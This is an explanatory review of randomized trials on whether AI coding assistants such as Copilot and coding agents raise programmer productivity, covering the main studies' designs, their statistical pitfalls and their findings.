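# Do coding assistants raise programmer productivity? The randomized trials and their limits

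## What the experiments compare and how to read their numbers

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a large language model to help people write software. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Computer code is also text, so a language model can produce working code. Companies have sold coding assistants widely since 2022, and researchers have been testing for just as long whether programmers get more done with them. Their strongest method is the randomized trial, an experiment that randomly assigns which programmers can use the tool, or which tasks they can use it for.

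The trials produced conflicting results. In an early one, programmers with an assistant finished a small task in less than half the time others needed. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. Some of the difference comes from the tools, people and tasks studied, and some from how researchers define productivity. In a literature review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or closely related concepts, while a single study typically uses about five. For example, researchers may time a task, count code changes per week, or ask programmers how their day went.

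### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of coding assistant suggests code as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, which went on general release in June 2022, runs inside the editor and proposes the rest of the line or a whole function. The programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing.

Chat came next, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Programmers asked it to explain unfamiliar code or find a bug, and copied the answers into their files by hand. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the next step to September 2023, when Copilot and a rival editor called Cursor added a chat window to the editor and gave the chatbot direct access to the project's code.

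Coding agents followed in early 2025. The programmer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs tests and corrects its own work while the programmer watches. Since May 2025, programmers have also been able to give a task to an agent that works unattended and proposes a finished set of changes.

The trials lag behind current tools, and most of the evidence concerns line completion. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) tested Copilot in May and June 2022. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2025) analysed three company trials of Copilot from 2022 and 2023. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) tested line completion at Google in summer 2024, along with two newer features, one that adapts pasted code to its surroundings and one that turns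 a written request into code.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the first of these trials to include chat and agents, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the developers in their trial mostly used Cursor, which by then offered both. METR (2026) started a follow-up trial in August 2025, as developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Even that trial predates the models on sale in late 2026.

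### Why chance, and what it assigns

Suppose a company gives Copilot to anyone who asks, and the keenest programmers, who already write more code than their colleagues, ask first. Six months later the users are ahead of the non-users, but they would have been ahead without the tool too. This is a selection effect, which means the two groups differ in a way that affects the result. An analyst can adjust for past output but not for unrecorded differences, such as a programmer having signed up because a big coding project was about to start. If the company instead chooses at random who is offered the tool, the groups are alike on average in both recorded and unrecorded traits, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the offer.

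Cui and colleagues estimated Copilot's effect at the same companies in two ways, by tracking output as developers adopted it and by running randomized experiments. At Microsoft, the adoption estimate was a 7.6% rise in output and the experimental estimate was 27.4%. At Accenture, a consulting firm, the adoption estimate was the higher one, at 52.7% compared with 17.9%. The experimental figures are imprecise, so luck may account for part of both gaps, but these results give no simple rule, such as always discounting, for correcting non-random comparisons of users with non-users.

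A trial can randomly assign people, teams or tasks. Assigning people is the simplest design, but programmers differ enormously from one another, so detecting a modest effect takes a large trial. Assigning whole teams makes sense where colleagues share code and habits, since a tool given to one developer would also affect the others' work. However, this leaves fewer independent units. The 1,130 developers whom Microsoft assigned by team made up only about 180 teams.

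Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI lets each developer serve as their own comparison. This allowed Becker and colleagues to run their trial with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks. METR notes that assigning developers instead would give a trial less power to detect an effect. Becker's developers had to write down each task before it was randomly assigned, because otherwise AI could have changed what counted as a task.

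| Trial | Period | Tool | What chance assigned | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Line completion | People | Time on one set task |
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022–December 2023 | Line completion | People and teams | Weekly output |
| Paradis and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Line completion and two newer features | People | Time on one set task |
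| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | Chat and agent | Tasks | Time on developers' own tasks |
| METR | From August 2025 | Latest tools, increasingly agents | Tasks | Time on developers' own tasks |

In most of these trials, participants could choose not to use the tool they were offered. The effect of access is the average effect on everyone who was offered the tool, while the effect of use is the average effect on those who used it because they were offered it. The two can differ substantially.

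Random assignment lets a trial estimate the average effect of AI. Nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so the effect on any single task remains unknown. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed the public data of Becker and colleagues and found them consistent with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### What the other group works with

Every result is relative to a control condition, in which programmers almost always have other sources of help. The control group of Peng and colleagues could search the internet and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Becker and colleagues barred generative AI from the control tasks but allowed search engines. Both trials therefore measure what AI adds for people who already have the web and its community sites. Because neither trial removed access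 to Stack Overflow, they don't show how programmers would fare with a chatbot in its place.

The control condition has also changed over time. In the spring of 2022, programmers normally worked without AI. By 2025 search engines were using AI behind the scenes, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge about their own control tasks. The later company trials in Cui and colleagues' data began after ChatGPT's release. Those firms withheld Copilot from the control group, but some of that group may have used a chatbot anyway. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and list the choice of controls among the main difficulties. This choice affects external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, tools and times, because a comparison with "no AI" becomes less relevant as fewer people work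 that way.

### One scale for speed

In Peng and colleagues' trial, programmers took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without. That is 55.8% less time, which the paper describes as "55.8% faster", but finishing a task in half the time means working 100% faster, not 50%. Paradis and colleagues make the same mistake when they present a 21% cut in time as a 21% increase in speed. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that their use of "speedup" is "a mild abuse of language".

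The speed ratio avoids the muddle:

speed ratio = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A ratio of 2 means programmers worked twice as fast with the assistant, and a ratio below 1 means they worked more slowly. The ratio is 1 divided by the fraction of the original time still needed, so a task that takes 55.8% less time has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.442 = 2.26.

| Change in time | Minutes with AI for a 100-minute job | Speed ratio | Jobs finished per hour |
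|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less | 44.2 | 2.26 | 126% more |
| 21% less | 79 | 1.27 | 27% more |
| 19% more | 119 | 0.84 | 16% fewer |

A trial's result also depends on how it averages across tasks. If AI lengthens one task from 10 minutes to 20 and shortens another from 100 to 50, total time falls from 110 minutes to 70, a saving of 36%. But the average of the two time ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, which looks like a 25% slowdown. A regression on the logarithm of time, which both Paradis and colleagues and Becker and colleagues use, would show no change. All three calculations are correct, but they average the data differently. Lijo found that the data behind the 19% slowdown give 24% under a different average, so small differences between trials deserve little attention.

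### Counting output

Companies rarely time their programmers, so workplace trials count output such as commits, builds and pull requests. A commit is a set of related code changes that a programmer saves with a short description and can later undo. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a program that runs, and it can succeed or fail. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits to a shared code base, where colleagues review it and merge it if they approve. Cui and colleagues treat the pull request as the closest thing to a unit of work, but warn that its usual size differs between organizations.

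A percentage gain in output and a percentage saving in time are different quantities. Halving the time per job allows twice as many jobs, so a 50% saving in time matches a 100% gain in output. By the same calculation, the 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues report would match a time saving of about 21% per pull request.

That holds only if programmers spend the same hours on code as before and pull requests stay the same size. Becker and colleagues note that people with AI can raise the counts by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests or by writing longer code that does nothing extra. Time savings may also not show up in the totals. A programmer who codes for two hours of an eight-hour day and becomes twice as fast saves one hour, an eighth of the day, but may spend it in a meeting instead of writing more code.

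### Margins of error

Rerunning a trial with different people or a different random assignment would produce a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If researchers calculated one for each of many trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. Cui and colleagues' estimate of 26% has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so its interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

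When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, and researchers call the result not statistically significant. This does not show that the effect is zero. After adjusting for experience and other traits, Paradis and colleagues estimate 21% less time with AI, with an interval from about 40% less to 3% more. Neither "no effect" nor "21%" alone summarizes that result well. Even a significant result can be imprecise. Peng and colleagues' interval runs from 21% to 89% less time, which means working between 1.27 and about 9 times as fast.

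Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. More people or tasks raise it, and noise lowers it. Weekly output is very noisy. Before the Microsoft trial, developers completed an average of 0.9 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation (the usual distance from that average) of 1.5, and they completed none in more than 60% of weeks. This is why the estimate still has such a wide interval, even with nearly 5,000 developers across three companies.

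Pooling studies narrows the interval but makes the result harder to interpret. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized. Nine of the studies measured time on tasks, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. To put these measures on a common scale, they divided each difference by its standard deviation, and got a pooled effect of 0.33 with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. Laboratory studies averaged 0.73, and studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change, averaged 0.01. Both averages lie outside the pooled interval, which describes the average across different kinds of studies and is a poor guide to any one workplace.

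### Speed, output, quality and value

METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If the work takes one hour instead of ten by hand, speed has increased tenfold and output has increased by one dashboard. Neither figure measures quality or value. The charts may be wrong, and a researcher who skips checking them will look even faster. The project may also never have needed a dashboard, and without AI the researcher would have skipped it.

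Completion time does not measure the value of the code, and trials differ in how they account for its quality. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the code passed twelve automatic tests and did not study its quality further. Becker and colleagues included the time developers spent on changes that reviewers requested. The projects had strict reviewers, which kept quality roughly level.

METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, uses an example to show how much a speedup can differ from the gain in value. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer instead fills the day with four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, the gain is 50%. The gain in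 value lies between the two, provided the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and plans the day accordingly. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises by 41%.

The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks but not others. In METR's second example, pull requests that took five hours now take one, and the three figures become 67%, 124% and 200%. A trial on tasks from before AI would measure the 67%, while programmers who judge AI by the work they do today are reporting something like the 200%. The developers in METR's own trials chose their tasks knowing that AI might be randomly allowed or forbidden, so their results probably fall somewhere in between.

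## Time taken on a task set by the researchers

The most direct way to test whether a coding assistant saves time is to set all participants the same task, decide at random who may use the assistant, and compare the two groups' average finishing times. Researchers also need a rule for when the task is finished, and another for people who give up and so have no finishing time.

### The HTTP-server trial

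Peng and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They worked at Microsoft, MIT and GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot. They advertised for experienced JavaScript programmers on Upwork, a site where companies hire freelancers, and 95 people accepted an offer. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it.

Participants had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. HTTP is the set of rules browsers and servers use to request and send web pages. The program had to read a request, supplied as text, and return either the requested file or the correct error code, such as 404 for a file that doesn't exist. Participants started with skeleton code and twelve automatic tests, which they could read but not alter. Their time ran from when they created a personal copy of these files to their first upload that passed all twelve tests.

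Participants earned more if they finished faster, from $160 for finishing within 30 minutes to $80 for 61 to 90 minutes and $20 for more than 150. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. The control group could use only its usual sources, such as Stack Overflow.

In each group 35 people finished, which is 78% of those with Copilot and 70% of those without. A gap that small could easily be chance. The average times of 71 and 161 minutes, and the resulting 55.8% saving, include only the people who finished.

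Leaving out the other 25 people weakens the comparison. Random assignment balanced the original groups of 45 and 50, but the 35 people who remained in each may not be comparable. If those who gave up were struggling programmers, the control group lost more of its slowest members, and the true saving is larger than 55.8%. If Copilot's mistakes caused some people to give up who would have finished slowly by hand, the true saving is smaller. Five members of the Copilot group also started without the tool because they hadn't completed the sign-up, which would tend to reduce the measured effect.

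The recorded time also included any breaks. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. The pay scale gave nobody a reason to hurry after 150 minutes, so part of that time may have been idle. Peng and colleagues report that their result holds up without these four people. It seems safe to conclude that Copilot saved a lot of time on this task, but with an interval of 21% to 89%, it is much less clear whether it saved a quarter of the time or three quarters.

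### A harder task at Google

Paradis and colleagues started from the HTTP-server task and looked for one closer to ordinary work at Google. They gave participants ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and asked them to build a service that records messages from an invented product in Google's internal storage. Participants had to search and edit existing code, write new code, and update the build and test files until all the tests passed.

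The 96 participants were full-time Google engineers who had been there for at least a year and knew C++, the language of the task. The researchers trained everyone on the AI features before randomly assigning half to work without AI, so the training can't explain the difference between the groups. All but three people finished, so dropouts are a much smaller worry than in the HTTP-server trial.

Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the 114 minutes averaged by those without it, although the published estimate is 21%. The researchers analyzed the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to a few very long sessions, and on that scale the AI group took about a quarter less time. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference.

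However, the AI group happened to include more people who code for at least five hours a day (44%, compared with 28%), and such people generally took about 32% less time. Adjusting for this and other traits, such as seniority, lowers the estimate to 21% and raises the probability of getting such a gap by chance to about 9%. The evidence is weaker still when the gap is measured in minutes, since 18 minutes is only about one and a half standard errors.

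AI probably helped, though perhaps only slightly. Paradis and colleagues think their result differs from that of the HTTP-server trial mainly because freelancers vary more in skill and experience than Google engineers do. That is plausible, but the real difference may be smaller than the one between the headline figures, because the two intervals overlap and a true saving of 30% would lie well inside both.

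### Two smaller studies

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, found no clear time saving. They recruited 24 people, all but one of them students, and used three small Python tasks: editing a table of data, collecting the links on a web page and drawing a chart. Each person did one task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older completion feature that suggests one word or symbol at a time. Participants could search the web throughout and had about 20 minutes for each task.

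Participants averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also failed more often with Copilot, five times compared with two. In three of the five cases, Copilot had produced faulty code and the participant ran out of time trying to fix it. The averages again leave out the failures. If each failure is counted as 20 minutes, the two averages are within half a minute of each other.

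The study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Only eight people did each task in each condition, and on the easiest task their times with Copilot ranged from 1 minute 18 seconds to just over 20 minutes. With that much variation, a researcher could easily miss a time saving of a fifth.

Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of unfinished tasks by counting partial progress. They split each of three Python tasks into small requirements and gave participants about 15 minutes per task. All 24 participants worked once with only a web browser, once with Copilot and once with a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers varied which task went with which tool, and in what order.

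With either assistant, participants met about 65% more requirements per minute, and the share of requirements they met correctly didn't differ significantly. Weber and colleagues describe this as matching the 56% in the HTTP-server trial, but that figure is a reduction in completion time, which means participants there worked 2.26 times as fast with the assistant, compared with 1.65 times in Weber and colleagues' trial.

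| Study | Participants | Assistant | Result without AI | Result with AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 24, mostly students | Copilot | 10 min 23 s | 9 min 18 s | 1.12 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Three Google features | 114 min | 96 min | 1.19 (1.27 adjusted) |
| Weber and colleagues | 24, mixed experience | Copilot or GPT-3 chat | Baseline | 65% more requirements per minute | 1.65 |
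| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Copilot | 161 min | 71 min | 2.26 |

*Echoes of AI* (2025), another set-task experiment, found that the median time on the first task was 30.7% shorter with an assistant, which is in the middle of this range.

These results come from older tools, so the ratios in the table are not estimates of what a current assistant does. The Copilot of 2022 ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, which shares only its name with the company's later coding agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) classes all the earlier productivity research it reviews, including the HTTP-server trial, as work on a first generation of completion and chat tools.

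### Agents on set tasks

Most set-task studies of agents have compared them with other assistants. In April and May 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues ran what they call the first controlled study of people working with coding agents, reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025). Their 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly and had never used an agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with the agent OpenHands, in random order, on problems of the same type, which included fixing bugs and adding features in large public projects.

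With the agent, participants' solutions were 35% more correct on average, and they spent about half as much of their own time. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The result is still striking because participants were using the agent for the first time but already knew Copilot.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game, a variation on tic-tac-toe, within 50 minutes. It randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code less well.

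Neither study had a group working entirely without AI, so both estimate what an agent adds to an earlier kind of assistance. Balepur and colleagues chose a restricted chatbot partly because people told to avoid AI often use it anyway. Weber and colleagues had already had to exclude participants who used ChatGPT in the browser during the part of their study without AI. Multiplying the halving of user time in Chen's study by the 2.26-fold speedup in the HTTP-server trial would not show that agents make people four or five times as fast, because the tasks, people and comparison tools all differ.

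*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industrial comparison that did include developers without AI, reports two days of set tasks in robotics. On the first day, developers with an agent finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit, and on every task they took at least as long as those without AI. On one 30-minute task, the two developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. Two people per condition on each task are too few to estimate the average effect of agents reliably, but the results suggest that an agent can slow developers down in specialized work.

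### From one task to "more productive"

People often generalize from a result like the HTTP-server trial's to all programming. This assumes that the task is typical of programming work, that the model is no better at it than at ordinary work, that code is finished once it passes the tests, and that people new to the code gain as much as people who know it well. Peng and colleagues consider what would follow if their 55.8% figure applied to the 4.6 million Americans in computing jobs, who earned $464.8 billion in 2021, but they warn that the benefit may vary between tasks.

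**Is the task typical?** A task is typical enough if the assistant speeds it up by about as much as it speeds up programmers' other work. There are good reasons to doubt that this is true of the HTTP-server task. The brief lists every requirement in about twenty lines. One person can do the whole job, almost from scratch, without asking anybody what the customer wants or what another team's code does. In ordinary work, settling such questions can take longer than writing the code. Professional programmers also rarely write their own HTTP server, because they can use an existing one.

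A complete task description can also serve as a prompt with little change. When Weber and colleagues piloted their tasks, they found that an assistant could complete them if given just the requirements, so they broke the instructions into steps. One of their participants said that real coding tasks rarely come in a form that can be pasted into a prompt, and that writing the prompt takes time. Agents make this problem worse. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which researchers pasted their study's task descriptions into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It completed two of three map-making tasks with no further help. The recorded time didn't include writing the descriptions, because the researchers had already done that.

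The model's training data almost certainly included an unusually large number of programs similar to the task. HTTP is a public standard, and toy servers are a common programming exercise, so many worked examples are online. Vaithilingam and colleagues note that Codex was trained on 54 million public code repositories. A company's private code, by contrast, depends on internal libraries and conventions that may be missing from a public model's training data. The effect was smaller at Google, where the task relied on internal systems, as one would expect if familiarity mattered. But Google's tools and engineers were also different, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap familiarity explains.

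Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing tasks. Balepur and colleagues made up a game in which each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. A model trained on thousands of tic-tac-toe programs still has a considerable advantage on such a task. A better test would compare the same assistant's effect on two tasks that people without AI find equally hard, one in a popular public format and one in a newly invented format.

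An HTTP server that passed the tests was finished only by the rules of the experiment. The brief stated that the program didn't need to handle actual network traffic, so it could pass without being able to serve a web page to anybody. It also didn't need to answer the request that a browser sends when someone opens a site's home page. The brief didn't mention blocking requests for files outside the permitted folder, and failing to block them is a well-known security hole in web servers.

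These omissions are reasonable in a one-hour exercise, but they mean that timing stopped before much of the checking that real software needs. The 55.8% overstates the time saved on finished software if Copilot users had more left to fix at that point, and understates it if their code was better. We can't tell which from the trial. Copilot users could have had more left to fix if they worked like one of Weber's participants, who copied in the task description, let Copilot write most of the code, and finished in just under four minutes without checking it thoroughly.

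The result of the HTTP-server trial may not apply to programmers who know the code they are working on, because every participant was seeing the skeleton for the first time. Someone who has maintained a program for years knows where things are and why an odd-looking line is there. An assistant that mostly supplies missing knowledge would help that person less. The Google trial doesn't settle this, because its engineers knew the company's systems but not the code they had to edit.

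Differences between participants don't settle whether the time savings carry over to projects programmers know well, either. Peng and colleagues estimated that Copilot saved about eight minutes less for each additional year of programming experience, although the evidence was borderline. Paradis and colleagues found signs that senior engineers gained more, but these were far too weak to rely on. In any case, an experienced programmer may not know a particular project. In METR's 2025 trial, people worked on projects they knew well and took longer with AI. That result casts doubt on the assumption that the savings carry over, but the trial didn't isolate familiarity as the cause.

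Gains differed between set tasks and real work in the studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, which suggests that the four assumptions don't usually all hold. Company studies averaged a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, much closer to the open-source result than to the laboratory result of 0.73. The type of setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. There were only three company studies, and part of the gap may come from the measures, because field researchers often counted code changes instead of timing tasks. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a laboratory result will hold in a company.

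### Why set a task at all?

The advantage of set tasks is that the assistant can't change what is being counted. In ordinary work it can, for instance when programmers submit smaller pull requests. Even on a task written down in advance, a programmer may add extra tests or features because AI makes them easy to add. The task then takes longer but the result is better, and you can't tell from the time alone which effect was larger. In the HTTP-server trial, everyone had to pass the same twelve tests, so Copilot could change how long the task took but not what it required.

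Set tasks are well suited to measuring what a tool can do on a defined job, but they have two limitations. The average time leaves out people who give up, and solutions that pass the same tests can still differ in quality. Researchers can reduce both problems. Counting requirements met, as Weber and colleagues did, gives credit for unfinished work. Balepur and colleagues hid their 15-rule marking scheme from participants so that nobody could write code just to satisfy it.

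Researchers can also reuse a set task and change only the tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, compared two AI models this way but had no group without AI.

But a task becomes less useful as a measure when tools improve. In Balepur's study, students using the chatbot did better on the game if they knew more about web programming, but nearly everyone using the agent scored highly, whatever they knew beforehand. Once a tool can do almost the whole job, the results no longer show much about the person using it, and a better tool has little room to score higher. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by choosing problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone. That leaves work for the programmer but biases the sample against the agent, since programmers' ordinary work includes many jobs an agent can do unaided.

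## Output counted at work

Researchers can also leave programmers to their ordinary work and count what they finish. The systems that store a company's code log every commit, build and pull request, so researchers only have to offer the assistant to randomly chosen developers and compare their totals with those of the other developers over weeks or months. The results include work on old code, odd bugs and interruptions, which a set task leaves out. But researchers can't control the size of the units they count, since a pull request can be a one-word correction or a month's work.

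### Three company trials of Copilot

Most of the randomized evidence of this kind comes from Cui and colleagues. Their data cover Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to help decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and shared the data with the researchers. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft, which owns Copilot.

Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. The company emailed only a randomly chosen half an invitation to sign up for Copilot. Accenture started in July 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia and offered Copilot to 61% of them. It also held a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams to use the tool. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers in the autumn of 2023 and randomized only the date, so some teams started up to six weeks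 before others. Cui and colleagues excluded people who weren't software developers, had changed organization or left, or had started using Copilot too early, which left 4,867 developers.

The table gives the estimated percentage change for developers who used Copilot because their company offered it, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
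| Pull requests | +27.38 (12.88) | +17.94 (18.72) | +54.03 (42.63) | +26.08 (10.3) |
| Commits | +18.32 (11.25) | −4.48 (21.88) | No data | +13.55 (10.0) |
| Builds | +23.19 (14.20) | +92.40 (26.78) | No data | +38.38 (12.55) |
| Build success rate | −1.34 (4.23) | −17.40 (7.12) | No data | −5.53 (3.64) |

The pooled column gives more precise estimates more weight. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers, but its estimate for pull requests is so imprecise that it gets only 6% of the weight. Microsoft gets 64% and Accenture 30%, so the pooled estimate of 26% largely reflects Microsoft's result. Microsoft was also the only company whose estimate for pull requests was statistically significant.

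The same percentage can mean different amounts of work. Microsoft's developers completed 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, so a 27% rise is about one more per month. Accenture's developers work on clients' live systems, where each change goes through several stages of review, and they averaged only 0.13 a week. An 18% rise for them is about one more pull request every ten months.

At Accenture, builds nearly doubled, but the success rate fell from about 51% to 42%. That works out to roughly 60% more successful builds and more than twice as many failed ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting a suggestion and then building the program to see whether it worked. Accenture's developers had been making only about one build a week, so a small change in habits could produce a large percentage increase. At Microsoft, the success rate hardly changed, and the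 share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers who received the invitation signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up then rose to 42.5% within two weeks.

The effect of access is therefore an average that includes many people who never opened the tool. Comparing only the users with the control group would bring back the selection effect. Cui and colleagues instead start from the effect of access and scale it up:

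effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in take-up

In a hypothetical trial, a company offers an assistant to a random half of its developers. In that half 40% use it, and in the other half nobody does. The half with the offer completes 4% more work on average than the other half. If the offer didn't change the output of the 60% who ignored it, the whole gain must have come from the 40% who used the tool, so their output rose by 4% ÷ 0.40, or 10%.

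The calculation assumes that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. Suppose that the invitation, or the training that came with it, also made everyone invited work slightly harder and added 1% to output. Only 3 of the 4 points would come from the assistant, and the true effect of use would be 7.5%. The lower the take-up, the more the division magnifies such an error. This is more of a concern at Accenture than at Microsoft, because Accenture's developers also had managers urging them to use a productivity tool and may have felt that someone was watching their output.

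Even if the assumption holds, the result describes only the people who used Copilot because it was offered to them. At Microsoft, where an email was the only encouragement, many of those who signed up probably expected Copilot to help them. At Accenture, some may have signed up to please a manager. The average effect could therefore differ between the companies even if Copilot would have the same effect on any given person at either one. Cui and colleagues also count people as users from the first time they try Copilot, even if they later stop using it.

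For the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, before many of the control group had Copilot, Cui and colleagues estimate that having access to it raised output by 3.9% and using it raised output by 22.2%. These estimates imply that take-up was on average only about 18 percentage points higher in the group given access than in the control group, because so few people had signed up before the reminders. At Accenture the estimates are 9.4% and 18.7%, which imply a difference of about 50 points.

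For a manager who plans to offer a tool and let staff decide whether to use it, the relevant measure is the effect of access at current adoption rates. By January 2024, three quarters of Microsoft's original treated group had tried Copilot. An effect of access measured when most people had barely heard of coding assistants is a poor forecast for a company where nearly everyone uses one.

### Why thousands of developers gave a noisy answer

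The pooled estimate has a wide interval, roughly 6% to 46%. At Microsoft's usual rate of output, the low end would mean one extra pull request every four or five months, and the high end would mean one every two or three weeks.

One reason is that many weeks had no pull requests (63% at Microsoft, 66% at the manufacturer and 87% at Accenture). Microsoft's data also include a week in which one developer completed 892, presumably with a script.

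Low take-up adds to the problem, because dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. In Microsoft's first 29 weeks, the standard error was 3.8 points for the effect of access and 22.0 points for the effect of use. The trial had enough developers to measure the effect of the email fairly well, but too few to do the same for the effect of using the tool.

The Microsoft trial also had less than two months in which the treated group used Copilot much more than the control group did. Take-up jumped only after the February reminders, and in April Microsoft gave the control group access, earlier than planned, because its members were asking for it. At the manufacturer, the last teams got access after six weeks.

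Cui and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each week according to the difference in take-up between the two groups. A week in March 2023 therefore counts for much more than one in October 2022, when hardly anyone in either group used Copilot. The method is sensible and other economists had used it before, but it matters a good deal here. Without the weights, the pooled rise in pull requests is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, so the 95% confidence interval, about −11% to 48%, includes zero.

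Researchers often register a trial in advance, publicly stating how they will analyze the data, so that readers know they didn't choose the method after seeing which one gave the clearest result. Cui and colleagues couldn't do this because the companies had designed and run the trials. They registered the study in October 2024, ten months after the last of the three trials had ended. The statistical significance of their main result depends on a choice they made after they had the data. This isn't evidence that they picked a method to suit the result, and they publish the weaker estimate too.

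Cui and colleagues also report a fourth trial, which Accenture began in April 2023 and abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Leaving this trial out of the main result was reasonable because nobody had recorded when the control group started using Copilot. Including it lowers the pooled rise to 21.3%, with an interval from about 2% to 41%.

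*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of 1,663 Microsoft and 311 Accenture developers that called its own estimates "not very precise". According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), that analysis put the rise in weekly pull requests at 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. These are earlier results from the same company trials as the 26% figure, so they shouldn't count as separate support for it.

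Another reason to suspect that 26% is too high is that imprecise studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate effects. If the true effect were 10%, a study this imprecise would reach significance only about one time in six, and its estimate would then almost always be 20% or more. Copilot probably raised the number of pull requests, but the lower half of the interval seems more likely than the upper half.

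### Newer and more experienced developers

At Microsoft, Copilot appeared to help newer employees more. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. Pull requests rose by 39% among the newer half and 13% among the rest. When they split developers by rank instead, the increases were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Commits and builds show the same pattern.

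Cui and colleagues state in their abstract that less experienced developers gained more, but the gaps by length of service and by rank could both easily be due to chance. If there were no real difference, gaps at least this large would arise 21% of the time for length of service and 13% for rank.

Other versions of the analysis give stronger evidence. Access to Copilot raised pull requests by 15% among newer employees and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving ones, a gap that chance would rarely produce. More of the newer employees had also tried Copilot by the end of the data (82%, compared with 72% of the others), but that difference looks too small to explain the whole gap in effects.

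However, when Cui and colleagues estimate the effect of use without weighting the weeks, they find that output rises 31% for newer employees and falls 18% for the rest. It seems unlikely that an optional completion tool cut experienced developers' output by almost a fifth. The estimates fairly consistently show newer employees benefiting more, but the size of the difference depends too much on the method to be a reliable basis for planning.

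### The Ant Group study

Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, report a larger gain at Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. In September 2023 the company gave some of its programmers CodeFuse, a language model it had built to help with coding. Those programmers' output, measured in lines of code, rose by 55% relative to their colleagues'.

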